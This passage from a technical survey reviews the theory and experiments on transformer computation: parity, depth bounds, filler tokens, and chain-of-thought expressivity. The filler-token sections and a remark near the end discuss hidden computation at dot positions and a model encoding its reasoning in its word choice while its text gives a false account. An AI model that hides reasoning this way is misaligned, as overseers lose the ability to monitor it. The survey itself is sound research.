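It is a common mistake to cite this work as proof that transformers cannot compute parity. Parity lies in TC0, and Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer softmax transformer for it in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. Suppose the input contains k ones. In the first layer, attention spreads evenly over all n positions, which tells each position the fraction k/n. The feed-forward part at position i then computes a scaled-down version of

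max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 · max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1),

which is 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise. Exactly one position now carries a mark, and k is odd exactly when that position is odd. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even positions, and the sign of the difference between their results is the answer.

With 1,000 positions, this network gives the right answer a probability of at most about 0.5000005. The margin over one half is as small as Hahn's result predicts, but it is always positive, and the network made no errors in tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits. Chiang and Cholak also showed that layer normalisation can enlarge the margin as much as desired if it omits the small constant that real implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

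Their network encodes position i as i/n, which a masked model can't do, because early positions have no information about how long the text will be. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) removed this and other unrealistic assumptions in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, but needed four layers instead of two. They also proved that a single layer of fixed size cannot compute parity, even with unlimited precision. Flipping any of the n input bits changes the parity, but for any function a one-layer transformer can compute, an average input has only about √n bits (ignoring powers of log n) whose flipping changes the result, or roughly 100 when n is 10,000.

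A single layer also cannot reliably compose two functions, such as finding a person's mother and then the mother's birthplace, if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves this.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional limit on ordinary masked transformers with several layers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. Their task is a chain of L lookup tables. The entry found in one table, together with an extra number, determines which entry to read in the next. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order and puts the extra numbers at the end. Because of masking, the positions that hold the tables can't see these numbers, so they can't merge two tables in advance. Only the last few positions have all the information, and they have to follow the chain roughly one table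 per layer.

The theorem says that L layers fail whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of heads, d the width of each head, p the number of bits per number and n the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a width that grows only as a power of log n is enough. One extra layer can thus replace an enormous amount of width.

But the exponent shrinks very quickly as layers are added. With 64 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers, H · d · p is 131,072, or 2^17. For one layer, the exponent is 1/16, so the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of at least 2^272 tokens, about 10^82. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, and the prompt would need about 10^1,310 tokens. Such models may well fail on much shorter prompts, but the proof does not show this.

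The proof depends on masking. A transformer whose positions can all attend to one another solves the same task with only about log L layers, because each table can look up its extra number and neighbouring tables can then merge. Chen and colleagues also show that proving a comparable limit for unmasked transformers would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because it would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits whose gates' outputs depend only on the number of 1s they receive. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that random restriction does not work on these circuits.

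### How far a given number of layers reaches

All these limits apply only once inputs are long enough. For example, hard attention cannot match brackets when the nesting depth is unlimited, but *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers can handle all brackets nested at most D deep.

For a real model, it is more useful to ask how long an input its layers can cover. A model can combine 64 shuffles of five objects by combining neighbours in pairs. Each round halves the number of shuffles, so six rounds are enough. In each round, attention fetches the neighbour's shuffle, and the feed-forward part looks up the product in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. If a round takes two layers, 64 shuffles take 12 layers, and a model with 100 layers can run 50 rounds, enough to combine 2^50 shuffles, or about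 a million billion. Combining a 256,000-token context window full of shuffles would take 18 rounds, or 36 layers.

Two layers a round is an assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out a complete construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, including bookkeeping that the simple picture omits. For example, each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so later layers have to erase old results. For an input of n tokens, they need

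4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 tokens, 80 layers 262,144 tokens and 100 layers about 8.4 million. Even at four layers a round, then, the standard example of a task beyond a single pass is within reach of an 80-layer model for any text that fits in a 256,000-token window.

The construction works for shuffles and for every other task that a finite automaton can do. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Each symbol corresponds to a table that gives a new state for every old one. Two such tables combine into one of the same size, so a transformer can combine them in pairs without first computing which state the automaton is in. Liu and colleagues had already shown that about log n layers are enough for every automaton. Merrill and Sabharwal's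 version uses a more standard architecture, and in a second variant the network repeats a single block of layers, using eight layers per round.

Many automata don't need log n layers. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every automaton breaks down into simple parts, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. If the parts are only counters and resettable memory cells, a transformer can imitate the whole automaton with a number of layers that depends on the number of states, not the input length. The obstacle is shuffling of the A5 kind. In one especially easy case, an agent walks left and right along a corridor and stops at the walls. Liu and colleagues found that two layers can track the agent for any corridor length and any number of moves. Their construction finds the last wall the agent hit and counts moves from there.

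Following references backwards through a text also takes fewer layers than steps. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied this in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* with a task they call k-hop. Take the string "baebcabebdea". It ends in "a", and the previous "a" was followed by "b", so one hop leads to that "b". The "b" before that one was followed by "c", so two hops lead to "c". Pointer doubling works here too, with every position doubling its reach in each layer. They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with one head and constant width are enough for k hops, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

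Trained networks with four, five and six layers learned the task up to about 4, 8 and 16 hops, respectively, on strings of 100 symbols, and their attention patterns closely matched the construction.

Sanford and colleagues also have evidence that k-hop needs about log k layers if the network isn't very wide. They showed that a cluster of computers with small memories can simulate each layer in a constant number of communication rounds. A well-known conjecture holds that such a cluster needs about log N rounds to tell whether N nodes form one ring or two rings of half the size. If the conjecture is true, these transformers can't do much better than doubling the number of hops with each layer.

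To find paths, Merrill and Sabharwal's network checks whether each pair of nodes is joined by a path of at most one link, then at most two, four, eight and so on. Two nodes are joined by a path of at most eight links exactly when some node is within four links of both. The whole procedure takes 2 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n nodes, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 for about two billion.

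This construction runs out of context window before it runs out of layers. For a graph of n nodes it needs n³ filler tokens, one for each combination of a start, a middle and an end node. A window of 256,000 tokens has room for at most 63 nodes, which need only 30 layers. A graph of 128 nodes would need about 2.1 million filler tokens.

### Depth against width

Adding width is a poor substitute for adding layers on these tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if its width grows as any polynomial in the input length n. So if TC0 differs from NC1, tracking shuffles with a fixed number of layers requires width that grows faster than any polynomial in n, while the number of layers needs to grow only as log n.

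They tested this by training transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles from A5, up to 1,024 in length. At each position, the network had to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. Merrill and Sabharwal measured the last position at which a network was still at least 95% accurate, and took the best of several training runs. One series of networks had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. The results fit two simple formulas well:

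layers = 4.8 · log₂(length) − 15.8

length = 7.2 · log₂(width) − 41.7

According to these formulas, a network with 6 layers and width 512 can track about 23 shuffles. Doubling the width raises the number to 30. Doubling the depth instead raises it to about 55, and doubling the depth again, to 24 layers, raises it to more than 300.

The depth result agrees well with the theory. Each doubling of the length required 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the construction, and at short lengths the trained networks needed far fewer layers than the construction, which would use 25 for 23 shuffles. The evidence on width is weaker. Taken literally, the second formula implies that a six-layer network would need a width of about 2^47 to track 300 shuffles, but the formula comes from only four widths and lengths between about 9 and 30. Over such a short range, exponential growth is hard to tell apart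 from a steep polynomial.

### Where pairing steps does not help

Shuffles of five items are easy to combine because two in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle, and there are only 120 possible shuffles. So a partial result takes no more space to describe than a single step, however many steps it covers.

Arbitrary circuits lack this property. Suppose a circuit has 64 wires at each level, and each gate takes two wires from the level below. A list of 64 gates is enough to describe one level. The combined effect of many levels is a function from 64 bits to 64 bits, and in general nobody knows a much shorter description of it than the circuit itself or a table with 2^64 rows. Combining levels in pairs therefore saves nothing, and the obvious way to evaluate the circuit is one level at a time.

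With two layers per level, a model with 100 layers can work through 50 levels. At the same rate, those 100 layers could combine 2^50 shuffles. We can therefore infer little from the number of layers alone about how many reasoning steps a model can fit into one pass, because each extra layer adds a fixed number of steps for some kinds of step and multiplies the number for others.

Even a circuit's depth can be reduced slightly. A gate's output depends on at most eight wires three levels below, so a table with 256 rows can replace three levels of gates. Replacing ten levels could require a table with 2^1,024 rows, so this method quickly becomes impractical.

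The difference also appears when depth grows with input length. Merrill and Sabharwal note that if b layers can combine two items, a number of layers proportional to b · log n can combine n of them, provided the grouping doesn't affect the result. They could not say whether this helps with multiplying long lists of matrices with arbitrary whole-number entries, since the partial products keep growing. Evaluating circuits takes more than (log n)^k layers for every fixed k unless NC = P, though this limit doesn't matter in practice for circuits with only a few levels.

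### What training finds, and at what lengths it works

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist. Training may fail to find them, and the weights it does find may work only at the lengths in the training data.

Weights that compute parity exist but are hard to find by training. Chiang and Cholak built a perfect parity network by hand, but reported that transformers did not learn the task in practice. Liu and colleagues had more success training small transformers of 1 to 16 layers, similar in design to GPT-2, to imitate 19 automata on random sequences of 100 symbols. One of the automata computes parity, and others track shuffles of five objects. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. Memorisation can't explain this, because the networks were trained on at most a million of the at least 2^100 possible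 sequences.

One likely reason for the difference is the feedback during training. Chiang and Cholak trained their networks to classify a whole string, whereas Liu and colleagues gave theirs the correct state after every symbol, so the early positions served as easy practice. When Liu and colleagues revealed the intermediate states only occasionally in a further experiment on shuffles, transformers often failed to learn the task. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads symbols one at a time and updates a memory, still learned it. Training was also unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell after rising.

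The networks did much worse on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues had trained the parity networks on strings in which about half the bits were 1. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and it was lowest for totals that had been rare in training. This suggests that the networks count the 1s and then rely on a memorised table of which totals are odd. That method is correct for every total in the table, but it is no use for a total the network has hardly ever seen. (It also explains how Liu and colleagues can describe a one-layer solution for parity although no single layer of fixed size can compute it: their feed-forward part grows with the length of the input.)

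Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training, partly because the networks had never seen the later position numbers. Randomly shifting the positions during training reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. The LSTM remained perfectly accurate, as did transformers that had learned to write down each state before computing the next and whose attention favoured recent tokens. These transformers did not need a shortcut, because writing down each state let them follow the automaton one step at a time.

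Merrill and Sabharwal's A5 experiments do not contradict this. They measured how far each network got within the lengths it had trained on, so their formulas describe what a network of a given depth can learn, not whether it would keep working on longer sequences.

Results at one length are also weak evidence about complexity classes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suggested training transformers on a problem believed to lie outside TC0. If a network generalised perfectly to harder cases, this would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. Success on sequences of 100 shuffles is not such a hint, because combining 100 shuffles in pairs takes only seven rounds, and the networks of Liu and colleagues had up to 16 layers. One network would have to remain accurate at lengths whose base-2 logarithm is well above its number of layers. For a 16-layer network that combines shuffles in pairs at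 each layer, this means far more than 65,536 shuffles.

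## What filler tokens add to a forward pass

Filler tokens are tokens without task content, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100. A hundred dots between a question and its answer give a model a hundred more positions. Each position can attend to the question and has its own vector in every layer, so the model can compute more intermediate values in parallel.

Filler tokens, such as dots, don't let a transformer compute a longer chain of values in one forward pass, because information still moves up one layer at every step. They only make the sums inside attention slightly deeper, since adding T numbers with two-input gates takes about log₂ T rounds. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated that one pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B over T tokens needs at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T operations in sequence.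 Increasing T from 1,024 to 131,072, a factor of 128, raises this bound by only about 1%, from 11,522 to 11,662.

The limit still applies if the model writes the dots itself. The passes then run one after another, but each outputs a dot regardless of what it computed, so the early layers of one pass can't use results from the late layers of the previous one. A model that chose between dots and dashes based on its results could get around the limit, but it would then be writing an encoded chain of thought.

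### Checking every triple

Suppose the task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The list −7, 2, 4, 5, 9 contains ten triples, so ten filler tokens give each triple its own token. In the first layer, three attention heads at each token fetch its three numbers, and the feed-forward network adds them and records a 1 if the sum is zero and a 0 otherwise. Only the token for −7, 2 and 5 records a 1. In the second layer, the answer position attends equally to the ten tokens and receives their average, 0.1. If no triple added up to zero, it would receive 0.

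A list of 100 numbers has 161,700 triples, so one token per triple fits in a 256,000-token context window. Two layers are still enough if the model can determine from each token's position which triple to check. Adding a third layer reduces the number of tokens to 4,950, one per pair. At each token, the model adds the two numbers in the pair, then searches the rest of the list for a number that brings the sum to zero.

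### What the padding theorems say

The question about triples can be written as a logical sentence with three variables, "there exist positions i, j and k whose numbers add up to zero." Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, extended the idea to every sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers, and so to every problem in log-time-uniform TC0. A sentence with v variables needs about n^v filler tokens, one for each assignment of positions to the variables. Each token computes whether the parts of the sentence are true under its assignment, and each layer handles one level of nesting. To evaluate "there exists k", the token for a given i and j attends equally to the n tokens that share its i and j, and checks whether the average of their truth values exceeds 1/(2n).

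Causal masking complicates this because a filler token can't attend to later ones. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore give each layer its own block of filler tokens, which attend to the previous block.

More filler can't take a transformer beyond TC0 as long as the number of tokens is polynomial in n, because the circuit for the longer text is only polynomially larger and has the same depth. Transformers with a fixed number of layers, log precision and polynomially many filler tokens therefore compute exactly TC0. The construction uses average-hard attention and one set of weights for all input lengths, so it matches the log-time-uniform version of the class.

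London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved a similar theorem by giving a filler token to every gate and every wire of a circuit. One transformer layer copies the gates' outputs to their wires, and the next adds up the wires that enter each gate, so two transformer layers compute one circuit layer. With log precision, the transformers again compute exactly the functions in TC0, and with constant precision, exactly those in AC0. The AC0 result assumes that a sum too large for the number format stays at the largest value. If sums wrapped around to the bottom of the range instead, a transformer could count modulo a fixed number, which AC0 circuits can't do.

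The networks may change with the input length n. Their width grows in proportion to log n, and their position encodings contain the circuit's wiring diagram. The networks match non-uniform circuits if the weights and encodings for each length can be chosen freely, and log-space-uniform circuits if a program with memory proportional to log n has to generate them.

Showing that transformers with filler match a circuit class doesn't show that filler adds anything, since transformers without it might already compute everything in the class. London and Kanade rule this out only for constant precision. In the non-uniform case, circuits of size n^c, for one fixed c, can simulate every constant-precision transformer without filler, but some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. In the uniform case, they could prove a gap only for transformers with the same fixed number of layers, and only with more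 than polynomially many filler tokens, for example n^(log n). They could not prove any gap for log precision, because the known lower bounds for threshold circuits show only that some problems need slightly more than n wires, and attention already connects about n² pairs of positions.

They did prove, again for constant precision, that filler cannot replace layers. For any number of layers, transformers with some larger number of layers can solve problems that the shallower ones cannot solve with any polynomial amount of filler. This follows from Johan Håstad's 1986 theorem about AC0 circuits and does not depend on a conjecture. With log precision, the corresponding limits still depend on conjectures such as TC0 ≠ NC1.

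### Training small networks to use dots

In early tests, the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered at once. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether transformers could learn to use filler. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a version of the zero-sum problem in which each item is a group of three digits. Three items match if they add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. With six items, the network learned the task with or without filler. With 12 items, it reached 100% accuracy with filler and 66% without, which is close to guessing. The networks without filler had trained for five times as many steps.

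Pfau and colleagues checked whether a trained network used the dots for useful computation by freezing it and retraining only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them.

The result is weaker evidence about what the architecture can compute than it looks. Pfau and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could have enough capacity for lists of up to 10,000 items without filler. They consider this estimate unrealistic because it ignores how hard the solution is to learn, but the network without filler may have failed at 12 items because training didn't find a solution that exists.

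Learning to use filler was also difficult. In the successful runs, half of the training examples replaced the dots with written sums of pairs, each of which could be computed independently. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, with 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without filler. They also tried written examples in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as in most human reasoning. In eight of nine runs, nothing the network learned from these examples carried over to the dots.

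London and Kanade had similar trouble with parity. They trained two-layer networks on strings of 20 to 300 bits, and none did better than chance until the training included hints. The hint at the j-th filler token was whether at least j of the bits were 1, as in the first layer of a threshold circuit for parity. With hints suited to each design, the accuracy of masked networks without filler had fallen to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits. Unmasked networks were nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and masked networks with filler did better than both.

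### Filler in large models

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that many off-the-shelf models can use filler, although these experiments suggested that ordinary text would not teach them to. The models saw ten solved examples, then a new problem followed by a count such as "1 2 3 …", and had to give the answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Dots, lorem ipsum, and repeating the problem five times all worked about as well as counting. Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, was the first model to benefit measurably from filler or repetition.

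Two papers from July 2026 extended these tests. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models about 100 counting tokens on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication problems. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public, on four kinds of short problem.

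| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | nested arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | Greenblatt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | nested arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | four-digit multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | nested arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% | Baherwani and colleagues |
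| Qwen3-235B | four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | adding two recalled facts | 21.1% | 24.1% | Brauer and colleagues |

The gains vary a lot by model, task and type of filler. Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 points on arithmetic with counting tokens but gained 15 when Greenblatt repeated the problem instead. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format. Very long filler often helps less than a moderate amount. Greenblatt couldn't tell whether filler helps with anything besides arithmetic, but filler also raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% on questions such as what the last letter of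 an Indian state's capital is.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, benefits more from filler on competition mathematics than Opus 4.5 did. Without a chain of thought or filler, it solved 77% of 897 problems. Counting to 100 added 9.5 points and counting to 500 added 12.4, more than half of what it had missed. Counting to 1,000 added slightly less. On most other tasks, the same filler did little. It added about four points on graduate-level science questions and on a hashing task, and it lowered the score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points when the count stopped at 10. Filler made no difference on three more tasks, but Astra already scored 99% or more on them, so they can't be used to tell whether filler helps.

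### What the model computes at the dots

The wording around the filler seems to matter little. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% on the competition problems when the prompt called the filler numbers distractors and 50.4% when it didn't explain them. This is some evidence against the objection that filler works like any other change of wording, perhaps by signalling that the problem deserves care.

Brauer and colleagues have more direct evidence that models compute at these positions. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since masking keeps those positions from using the question. They also paired problems that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which someone died, and replaced the stored vectors at one problem's filler positions with those from the other. With 100 dots as filler, the other problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking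 of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

The gain on systems of equations was large even though these problems are serial, with each step needing the result of the one before. To find 3da − 79 given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the model has to compute 102, then 81, then 243, then 164. Brauer and colleagues looked for these values by converting vectors from the middle layers into tokens, which the model normally does only after its last layer. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position, with early steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 dots as filler, they were spread over the filler positions but appeared in the same order of layers. Filler therefore did not lengthen the chain of steps. It probably helped by giving the model more room to carry out each step correctly.

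Some of the benefit does not come from extra work on the question. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, the gain remained in one setting, multiplication by Qwen3-235B without solved examples. They suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model distributes its attention. They also tried to strengthen the effect in the same model by reinforcement learning and by training on examples, but neither produced a benefit from filler that lasted at test time.

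Someone with access to the model's internals can often read the values at the filler positions, even though the output shows only dots. Brauer and colleagues had a second language model interpret the decoded tokens. With the best such judge, they recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, without training a decoder or using the correct answers.

Hidden parallel work can grow with the length of irrelevant text. Pfau and colleagues point out that any string can serve as filler if it takes little computation to produce, such as a restatement of the question. Several hundred words of pleasantries could let a model test hundreds of candidate answers at once, provided each test fits within its layers. Hidden serial work can't grow this way, apart from the small logarithmic term. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats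 the serial depth that a standard transformer can hide between readable tokens as proportional to its number of layers.

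## How a written chain of thought adds serial steps

Because each written token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, a result that used up every layer of one pass can go through all of them again. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can work through up to

(T + 1) · L

layers in sequence. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this the model's effective depth. With 80 layers and 1,000 tokens it is 80,080, whereas 1,000 filler tokens would leave it at 80.

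Only the generated token goes back to the first layer, so the model has to fit each intermediate result into the tokens it writes or recover it from the earlier text by attention. The proofs below mainly show that a fixed number of layers can do this.

### Combining shuffles one at a time

Combining a long list of shuffles of five objects is probably too hard for a single pass, but it becomes easy if the model writes down the running result after each shuffle. Li and colleagues write each shuffle as five numbers. To update the running result, the model takes each number in the next shuffle as a position in the current result and copies the number there.

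| Next shuffle | What the model copies | Running result it writes |
|---|---|---|
| (2 3 1 4 5) | the shuffle itself | (2 3 1 4 5) |
| (1 2 4 3 5) | numbers 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 of the last result | (2 3 4 1 5) |
| (5 4 3 2 1) | numbers 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the last result | (5 1 4 3 2) |

Computing each number takes two lookups. For the second number in the bottom row, one attention head fetches the second number of the third shuffle, which is 4. A head in the next layer then fetches the fourth number of the previous result, which is 1. Later shuffles take no more layers than earlier ones, so a network with a fixed number of layers can handle a list of any length if it writes one result per shuffle.

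The heads must also find the right place in the text, which is harder than it sounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solved this for networks without position encodings. Attention can only average, so a head that spreads its weight over i positions can compute 1/i or x/i, but not a whole number x. Fractions computed at different positions have different denominators, which makes them hard to compare. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the denominator by applying layer normalisation to x/i, 1/i and their negatives. The result depends only on x:

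φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2).

The score between a query φ(q) and a key φ(k) is then (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)), which is 1 if q = k and smaller otherwise. If q is 3, the keys 2, 3 and 4 score 0.990, 1 and 0.997, so a head that attends only to the highest-scoring key selects 3.

The differences shrink quickly, though. Near position 1,000, the neighbours' scores are within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of the maximum, and telling them apart takes about 40 bits. This is within the log precision assumption but exceeds the precision of the 16-bit formats that real models use, so real models must find positions another way.

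With this method, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton on n symbols by writing n + 1 tokens.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite number of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. At each step, its state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, whether the head moves left or right, and which state comes next.

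Merrill and Sabharwal's network writes one token per step, which records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move, because copying out the whole tape each time would take far too many tokens. The table shows an example in which a machine has run for five steps, starting at cell 0, with the states left out.

| Token | Cell under the head | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
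| 1 | 0 | A | right |
| 2 | 1 | B | right |
| 3 | 2 | C | left |
| 4 | 1 | D | left |
| 5 | 0 | E | right |

The tokens do not contain the cell numbers, so the network has to work them out. To write token 6, it first adds up the moves, 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1, and finds that the head is now on cell 1. It then searches for earlier tokens written when the head was on that cell. Tokens 2 and 4 both match, and a small extra term in the attention score favours the later one. The symbol under the head is therefore D. If no token matched, the cell would still be blank. The current state is in token 5, so the feed-forward part now has everything it needs to look up the machine's next step. (A similar lookup reads the input, which is on a separate tape.)

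A transformer can simulate each step of a Turing machine with a fixed number of layers, so simulating t steps takes t tokens, plus one for each symbol of the machine's output. Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape, so a single transformer of this kind can carry out any computation, given enough tokens and precision.

The proof assumes a fixed width, average-hard attention, and numbers whose bit count is proportional to log(n + t). The network also differs slightly from standard transformers in that no position attends to itself and layer normalisation can apply to a selected part of a vector instead of the whole.

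### How much power a given number of tokens adds

Conversely, a computer can simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t more. It computes n + t passes, each comparing a query with at most n + t keys, so the simulation takes about (n + t)² steps, ignoring powers of log n. The computer can save memory by storing only the tokens and recomputing everything else, which takes memory proportional to t + log n.

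| Tokens written | What a transformer can then solve | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| about log n | no known problem that one pass can't solve | TC0 |
| about n | everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps, including shuffles | about n² time and n memory |
| about n² | finding a path through one-way links | about n⁴ time and n² memory |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P | P |

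Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that a transformer writing about log n tokens before its answer can only solve problems in L. Li and colleagues lowered this limit to TC0 by noting that there are only polynomially many chains of that length. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel to find the one in which the model would write each token given the ones before it, and output the answer that follows that chain.

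This result concerns asymptotic growth, but short chains can still matter a great deal in practice. For example, twenty tokens raise the effective depth of an 80-layer model from 80 to 1,680 layers.

The last row is the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. The claim that a chain of thought lets a log-precision transformer solve more problems still depends on the conjecture that TC0 does not equal P. If the two were equal, a single pass could solve all the same problems. With a constant number of bits, the gain is proven, because a single pass lies in AC0 and cannot compute parity, while a transformer that writes a chain of n tokens can.

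Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning about Reasoning* that the hardest problems in NP cannot be solved with a chain of thought of polynomial length unless P = NP. Some polynomial lengths are also impractical, since a chain of n² tokens is a million tokens long for a 1,000-token prompt.

### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues proved a similar theorem for circuits. In their construction, each token the model writes is the value of one gate. The position encoding at each step contains the next gate's type and the indices of its inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs from the text, and the feed-forward part computes the gate. Suppose a circuit has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two gates, x₃ = NOT x₁ and x₄ = x₂ AND x₃. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model writes 1 for x₃ and then 1 for x₄, which is the circuit's output.

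A transformer can compute any circuit with T gates, however deep, by writing T chain-of-thought tokens. It needs only a fixed number of layers, a constant number of bits per number and a width proportional to log n, just enough to give every position a different encoding. Each input length has its own network, with the circuit's wiring diagram stored in the position encodings, so the theorem also covers non-uniform circuit families.

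Li and colleagues show that if the width may grow polynomially in n and the precision as log n, a transformer that writes T tokens can solve the same problems as circuits with about T + 1 gates, where each gate may itself be a whole TC0 computation. Each token thus adds one more constant-depth computation, which can use the results of all the earlier ones.

None of these constructions requires text that people can follow. Replacing the names of the 120 shuffles with 120 unrelated English words would change the network's tables for reading and writing tokens, but the rest of the computation could stay the same. A model could also encode its running results in its choice of words while the sentences gave a false account of its reasoning.

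### Less precision and less memory

Later constructions weaken these assumptions, usually with a tradeoff. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that a transformer whose weights and activations are restricted to three values can still simulate t steps with about t tokens, but its number of layers and width grow as log t.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) fixes both the network and its precision, and limits the model's attention to a window of recent tokens about as long as the part of the tape the Turing machine uses. Old tokens drop out of the window, so the model has to keep rewriting whatever it still needs. Simulating a machine that uses s cells takes about s tokens per step. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) reduced this to about s^c tokens per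 step, where c can be as small as desired if the network has enough heads and layers. For a tape of 1,000 cells, c = 0.1 would reduce the number from about 1,000 tokens per step to about two, ignoring constant factors.

Most proofs that transformers are Turing-complete use some form of hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for softmax attention, using a kind of network that can learn to handle inputs longer than those in training. To be Turing-complete on arbitrary texts, these networks need position encodings that represent the distance between two tokens. Without such encodings, they are Turing-complete only on very restricted inputs, such as strings of a single repeated letter.

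### How many tokens a problem needs

Theorists can prove little about the shortest chain of thought that lets an ordinary softmax transformer solve a problem. A problem outside TC0 needs more than about log n tokens, but stronger lower bounds apply only to simplified models.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on chain length for unique hard attention without relying on an unproven conjecture. It extends Hahn's argument, which fixes a small share of the input bits so that every vector depends on only a few of the bits left free. Fixing a constant number of further bits for each token in the chain then determines the whole chain, and therefore the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most of the input bits are still free when the answer is determined. This is impossible for parity,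 because flipping any free bit changes the answer, so the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to the input length n.

Tomlinson and colleagues instead limit the flow of information. In their model, wherever you cut the text in two, the first part can pass only a constant number of bits to the second, plus a constant number of tokens that the second part selects by attention.

| Problem | Tokens needed, at least about | Tokens that are enough, about | Model |
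|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n | hard attention |
| Middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers | n | n log n | hard attention |
| Median of n numbers | n | n | hard attention |
| Finding a path with V nodes and E one-way links | E log V | E log V | hard attention |
| Majority of n bits | n | n log n | limited information |
| Finding two numbers that add up to zero with the last one | n | n | limited information |
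| Finding a path with n nodes and m one-way links | m | n² | limited information |
| Following k pointers | more than a constant, if k grows | k | limited information |

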